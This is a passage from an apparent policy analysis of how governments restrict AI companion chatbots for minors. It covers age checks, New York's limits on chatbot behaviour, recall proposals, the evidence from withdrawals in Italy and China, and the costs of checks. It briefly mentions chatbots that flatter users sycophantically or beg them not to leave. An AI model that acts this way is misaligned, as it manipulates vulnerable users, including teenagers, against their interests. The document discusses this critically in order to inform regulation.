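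1. The company freezes every existing companion account 180 days after the bill becomes law.
2. It reopens an account only if the user proves they are an adult, for example with an identity document or a bank account. Typing in a birth date isn't enough.
3. It blocks anyone the check identifies as a minor, even if a parent consents.
4. It repeats the checks periodically.

Each violation could cost up to $250,000. The original bill would have required age checks for nearly every chatbot. EFF acknowledges that the amended version is narrower but still objects to its effects on privacy, speech and parental choice.

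It isn't obvious whether ChatGPT would count as a companion. Someone who tells it about a breakup is making an emotional disclosure, and a warm reply might count as a simulated emotional interaction. OpenAI could respond by excluding minors or giving them a version that avoids such conversations. That version would still help with homework, but it might turn away a teenager who wanted to talk about suicide.

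The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, apparently with no reported vote. The House passed its own package of child-safety measures in June, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the House speaker did not plan to act on AI before the November election. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

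California rejected a ban in 2025, when Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, lets minors keep using companion chatbots but puts requirements on the companies that offer them. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. It must also switch off lasting memory by default, assess risks before release and submit to independent audits. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

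A company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of these duties. Companies that earn little from teenagers may choose to exclude them, so SB 1119 could in effect ban minors from some services, even though Newsom opposed a ban.

New York's law targets how chatbots behave. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve features the law withholds from minors, including claiming human emotions, urging secrecy, and flattering or excessively agreeing with the user. The law covers general assistants as well as companions.

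This addresses the problem more directly than a hotline number does, since most of the chatbot messages that Moore and colleagues studied showed signs of sycophancy. An earlier draft restricted flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but the final text dropped that condition, so an AI tutor that praises a good question might now break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

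Another of the twelve features is the reuse of mental health details from an earlier session. Read strictly, the rule could prohibit OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The rule is meant to stop chatbots from exploiting what teenagers confide in them, but it could make them worse at detecting when a teenager is in danger.

### Approval before sale and recall

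Age limits restrict a whole type of product. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes that regulators judge each companion chatbot much as they judge a drug. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but Bernstein would have them look at its effect on health instead. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

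Many AI companions are already on sale, so Bernstein also wants regulators to be able to recall them. Companies would have to report harms, and a regulator could order them to disable a feature through a software update. An update is easy to deliver but may not fix the problem, as Tesla's Autopilot recall suggests. Bernstein expects most recalls to be voluntary, as they are for cars and drugs, because the threat of an order is usually enough. The brief also argues that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, and that only a standard binding all of them removes this disadvantage.

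Bernstein argues that bills like the GUARD Act amount to recalls, because a company can redesign its product and return to the market. The bill's text only partly supports this. It contains no procedure for showing that an AI companion is safe for minors, so a company could return to that market only by making a chatbot that no longer counts as a companion. Under drug-style approval, a companion that helped lonely 15-year-olds in a well-run trial could be sold to them.

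Getting that evidence would be hard. A trial of children's social development would take years, and the company would have replaced the model long before the trial ended. Serious harms are also rare. By the rule used earlier for Utah's prescription renewals, a company would need about 30,000 users with no serious harm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Regulators would probably have to accept evidence about features, such as whether the chatbot begs users not to leave.

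Requiring approval can also remove the more careful products first. Woebot Health closed its therapy app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT, which didn't claim to treat anything, stayed on the market. Bernstein's test would close that gap by covering products regardless of their stated purpose.

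### Prescription-only sale

Requiring a prescription is a milder restriction, and so far it has come up mainly for chatbots that treat illness, such as the hypothetical one the FDA presented to its advisers. In 2024, the agency cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression, but Rejoyn delivers set lessons and exercises and doesn't generate conversation.

A prescriber could withhold a therapy chatbot from someone with mania or psychosis, because the chatbot might encourage their delusions. If each of the 16 million heavy users assumed earlier needed one 20-minute appointment a year, this would take about 3,700 full-time prescribers, far fewer than the 51,000 clinicians needed to review flagged conversations. But no one would monitor users' conversations after the appointment.

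Prescription apps have a poor business record. Pear Therapeutics, which sold them for addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and blamed insurers for refusing to pay. If insurers also refused to pay for prescription chatbots, patients would have to pay for the appointment and the app, while a general chatbot would still be free.

### What happened when people lost access

The best-measured case is Italy. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April, when it restored access with clearer privacy information and a question about the user's age. The block therefore worked rather like one of Bernstein's recalls, although an age question wouldn't count as a check under the GUARD Act.

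Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared the hourly output on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass the block.

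Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports mixed effects among more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what people lose under a ban. Programmers are also unusually good at evading blocks, and neither paper measured whether anyone was lonelier or safer without ChatGPT.

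Losing an AI companion can be painful. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app, soon after the Italian authority had also acted against it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) used Reddit posts and experiments to show that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning. This is measured evidence of grief, but people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than most users, and the study doesn't show how they were doing a year later.

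Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day, and offered them interactive stories instead. It said minors made up less than 10% of its users. There is little evidence beyond anecdote of how the change affected them. The Wall Street Journal reported on teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters, but Character.AI doesn't appear to have published how many minors lied about their age, moved to another app or spent more time with friends.

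China's withdrawals affected far more people. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would remove user-created characters, including companions, tutors and role-playing partners. Qwen users would lose their past conversations, and some users protested. The new rules ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but both companies withdrew the feature from adults too.

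The reports of what followed contain no figures. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) describes a woman who felt that only AI listened when she complained about her misfortunes, while other people called her melodramatic. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), several other chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identities. ByteDance let Doubao users move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app, so some of the withdrawn companions may simply have moved there.

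OpenAI has also withdrawn a model that people were attached to. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and retired it again in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but with about 800 million weekly users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

Companies could learn much more from such withdrawals at little cost. In the three months between the publication of China's final rules and the date they took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba could have removed the feature from randomly chosen adults first, then surveyed both those adults and the ones who still had it.

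### Are people better off without a companion?

In an experiment on social media, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users spent more time with friends and family and became slightly happier. Giving up a companion chatbot might have different effects, because some of its users may have few friends to go back to.

The trials of chatbots themselves suggest that they bring short-term relief. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after a short conversation with a companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. The benefit seems to fade or disappear over longer periods:

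- Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran month-long randomised trials with 3,532 people, using models that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Extensive use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, although people became more attached.
- Li, Folk and colleagues assigned about 300 first-year students to text a chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or keep a short journal for two weeks. Texting a student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot did no better than the journal.

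Bernstein goes further and argues that companions worsen loneliness over time, though the evidence for that is weaker. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

People on both sides cite a survey by Maples and colleagues (2024) of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty (3%) said Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. If even a few were right, Replika saved lives. But the survey could not include anyone who had died, and probably missed most people who had quit because the app made them feel worse. The survey therefore can't show whether Replika prevents more suicides than it contributes to.

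Nearly all of these participants were adults, but the laws mostly concern children. The evidence on younger people comes mainly from surveys. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for mental health advice. About 13% had, which would be roughly 5.4 million people nationally, and 93% of those users found the advice helpful. But users tend to rate flattering advice highly, so these ratings don't show that the advice was good.

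On this evidence, people who use a companion chatbot for company would probably lose less in the long run than they expect if it were withdrawn. Users of a therapy chatbot seem likely to lose more, since Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. Restricting both products because they "engage with emotional disclosures" would remove the better-supported benefit of therapy chatbots along with the weaker benefit of companions.

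### Where people go instead

The closest measured case of people switching products comes from pornography sites. Many American states now require these sites to check ages, but some sites ignore the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that after such laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. A large share of the audience seems to have moved to companies that were ignoring the law, though the study measured searches rather than visits.

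For chatbots, the effect of switching depends on how many people stop and how much worse the replacement is:

harm avoided = users who stop × *h* − users who switch × (*h*′ − *h*)

Here *h* is the average net harm the restricted chatbot does to a user, and *h*′ is the same figure for the replacement. Suppose 1,000 teenagers lose access to a companion chatbot. Four hundred stop using companions, 300 switch to a foreign app, and 300 get past the age check and keep using the original as before. The restriction reduces harm only if the foreign app is less than about 2.3 times as harmful as the original. If the original did more good than harm, so that *h* is negative, even the teenagers who stop are worse off.

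Bernstein suggests that Apple and Google could remove foreign apps from their American app stores, and that payment companies could refuse to handle the apps' subscriptions, as they do for some gambling sites. This should work well against an app that a 13-year-old finds by browsing the store, but it does less about free websites, which a teenager can open in a browser.

Open-weight models are even harder to restrict. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on a home computer, with no age check and no company to notice a crisis. New York's law doesn't expressly ban this, as Popular AI points out, though someone who offers such a model to the public may count as an operator. Few children will set up a model themselves. They are more likely to use a website that somebody else has built on one, with the safety training removed and a friendly character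 added.

Supervision has the same weakness. A teenager who doesn't want a stranger reading their conversations can move to the same website as one who fails an age check.

### The case against bans

Huddleston, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a ban on chatbots would remove good uses along with bad ones. People with autism use them to prepare for difficult conversations, and blind people use them to describe their surroundings. A law also has to define the product in advance, so it could cover uses nobody has thought of yet. Huddleston would instead rely on parental controls, existing laws and safety testing by companies, and considers disclosure rules less restrictive than a ban.

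This is a strong argument against banning chatbots in general, but the GUARD Act now covers only companions for minors. A blind adult could still have ChatGPT describe a room, though they might have to prove their age if ChatGPT counted as a companion. The alternatives are also weaker than Huddleston suggests. Parents rarely use the controls companies offer, and general warnings do little to change how people use a chatbot's answers.

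The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that banning children from using chatbots would cut them off from support at night, or when the adults around them can't handle the conversation. More than 122 million Americans live in rural areas and other places short of mental health professionals, so many of these children have few alternatives. ITIF adds that children often get round bans, while adults have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

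ITIF proposes that Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once to signal to every app that the user is a child. This spares adults from age checks. A single switch should reach more families than separate controls for each app, but it protects only children whose parents switch it on, so it would still miss many of those whose parents pay least attention. California's system avoids this problem by requiring the operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account.

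ITIF also objects to rules against sycophancy because users prefer agreeable chatbots. They do, so companies will probably supply flattery, but that preference is weak evidence about whether flattery is good for a 14-year-old. ITIF's complaint that nobody can define sycophancy precisely is harder to answer, and New York may soon face this problem.

Both organisations expect bans to violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat a companion's output as protected speech, and that a jury in 2026 held Meta and YouTube liable for harmful design. The main chatbot ruling, Judge Conway's in the Setzer case, isn't much of a precedent because it was preliminary and the case later settled.

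In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, but in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A chatbot that plays a loving friend is neither pornography nor quite a video game. A court that saw it as interactive fiction would probably follow *Brown*, while one that saw the begging and flattery as product defects might uphold the restriction.

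### What age checks cost

In the Texas case, the pornography sites put the cost of age checks at $40,000 or more for every 100,000 users, or about 40 cents each. Americans accounted for 13% of ChatGPT's messages in 2025. If they also make up 13% of its 1.2 billion users, checking all of them would cost about $62 million. The table compares this with the earlier estimates for human review.

| Measure, for American users of ChatGPT | Cost |
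|---|---|
| One age check per user | $62 million, once |
| Flagged review with a 0.1% false positive rate, Kenyan pay | $75 million a year |
| The same review, American pay | $510 million a year |
| Reading every exchange, American pay | $35 billion a year |

The GUARD Act's periodic checks would add to the first figure, but most adults would presumably need only a quick confirmation. A company might lose more money from adults who leave because they don't want to show an identity document. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) projects "significant" one-time state costs for writing regulations and "major" yearly state costs for reporting on companies' audits, but its summary doesn't give an amount for either.

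Age checks make mistakes too. ITIF cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, which estimates age from a photo of the face. According to Yoti's documentation, this is the share it correctly estimates to be under 25. A service that used 25 as its threshold would stop nearly all teenagers who showed their own face, but teenagers could still use an older sibling's face. It would also send most adults aged 18 to 24, and some older ones, to a second check.

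A second check usually involves an identity document, which somebody can steal. In 2025 hackers obtained identity photos of about 70,000 Discord users from a contractor that handled customer support, including disputes about age. The GUARD Act would reduce this risk, but not remove it, by forbidding companies to keep such data longer than necessary. Still, an age check doesn't expose what a user has confided over months, as human review can.

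Regulators would also find an age limit easier to enforce than a duty to supervise. An inspector can open an account posing as a 15-year-old and see within minutes whether the companion starts chatting, much as officials send teenagers into shops to try to buy cigarettes. To test supervision, the inspector would have to plant realistic dangerous conversations, wait to see whether a reviewer noticed them, and judge whether the response would have helped.
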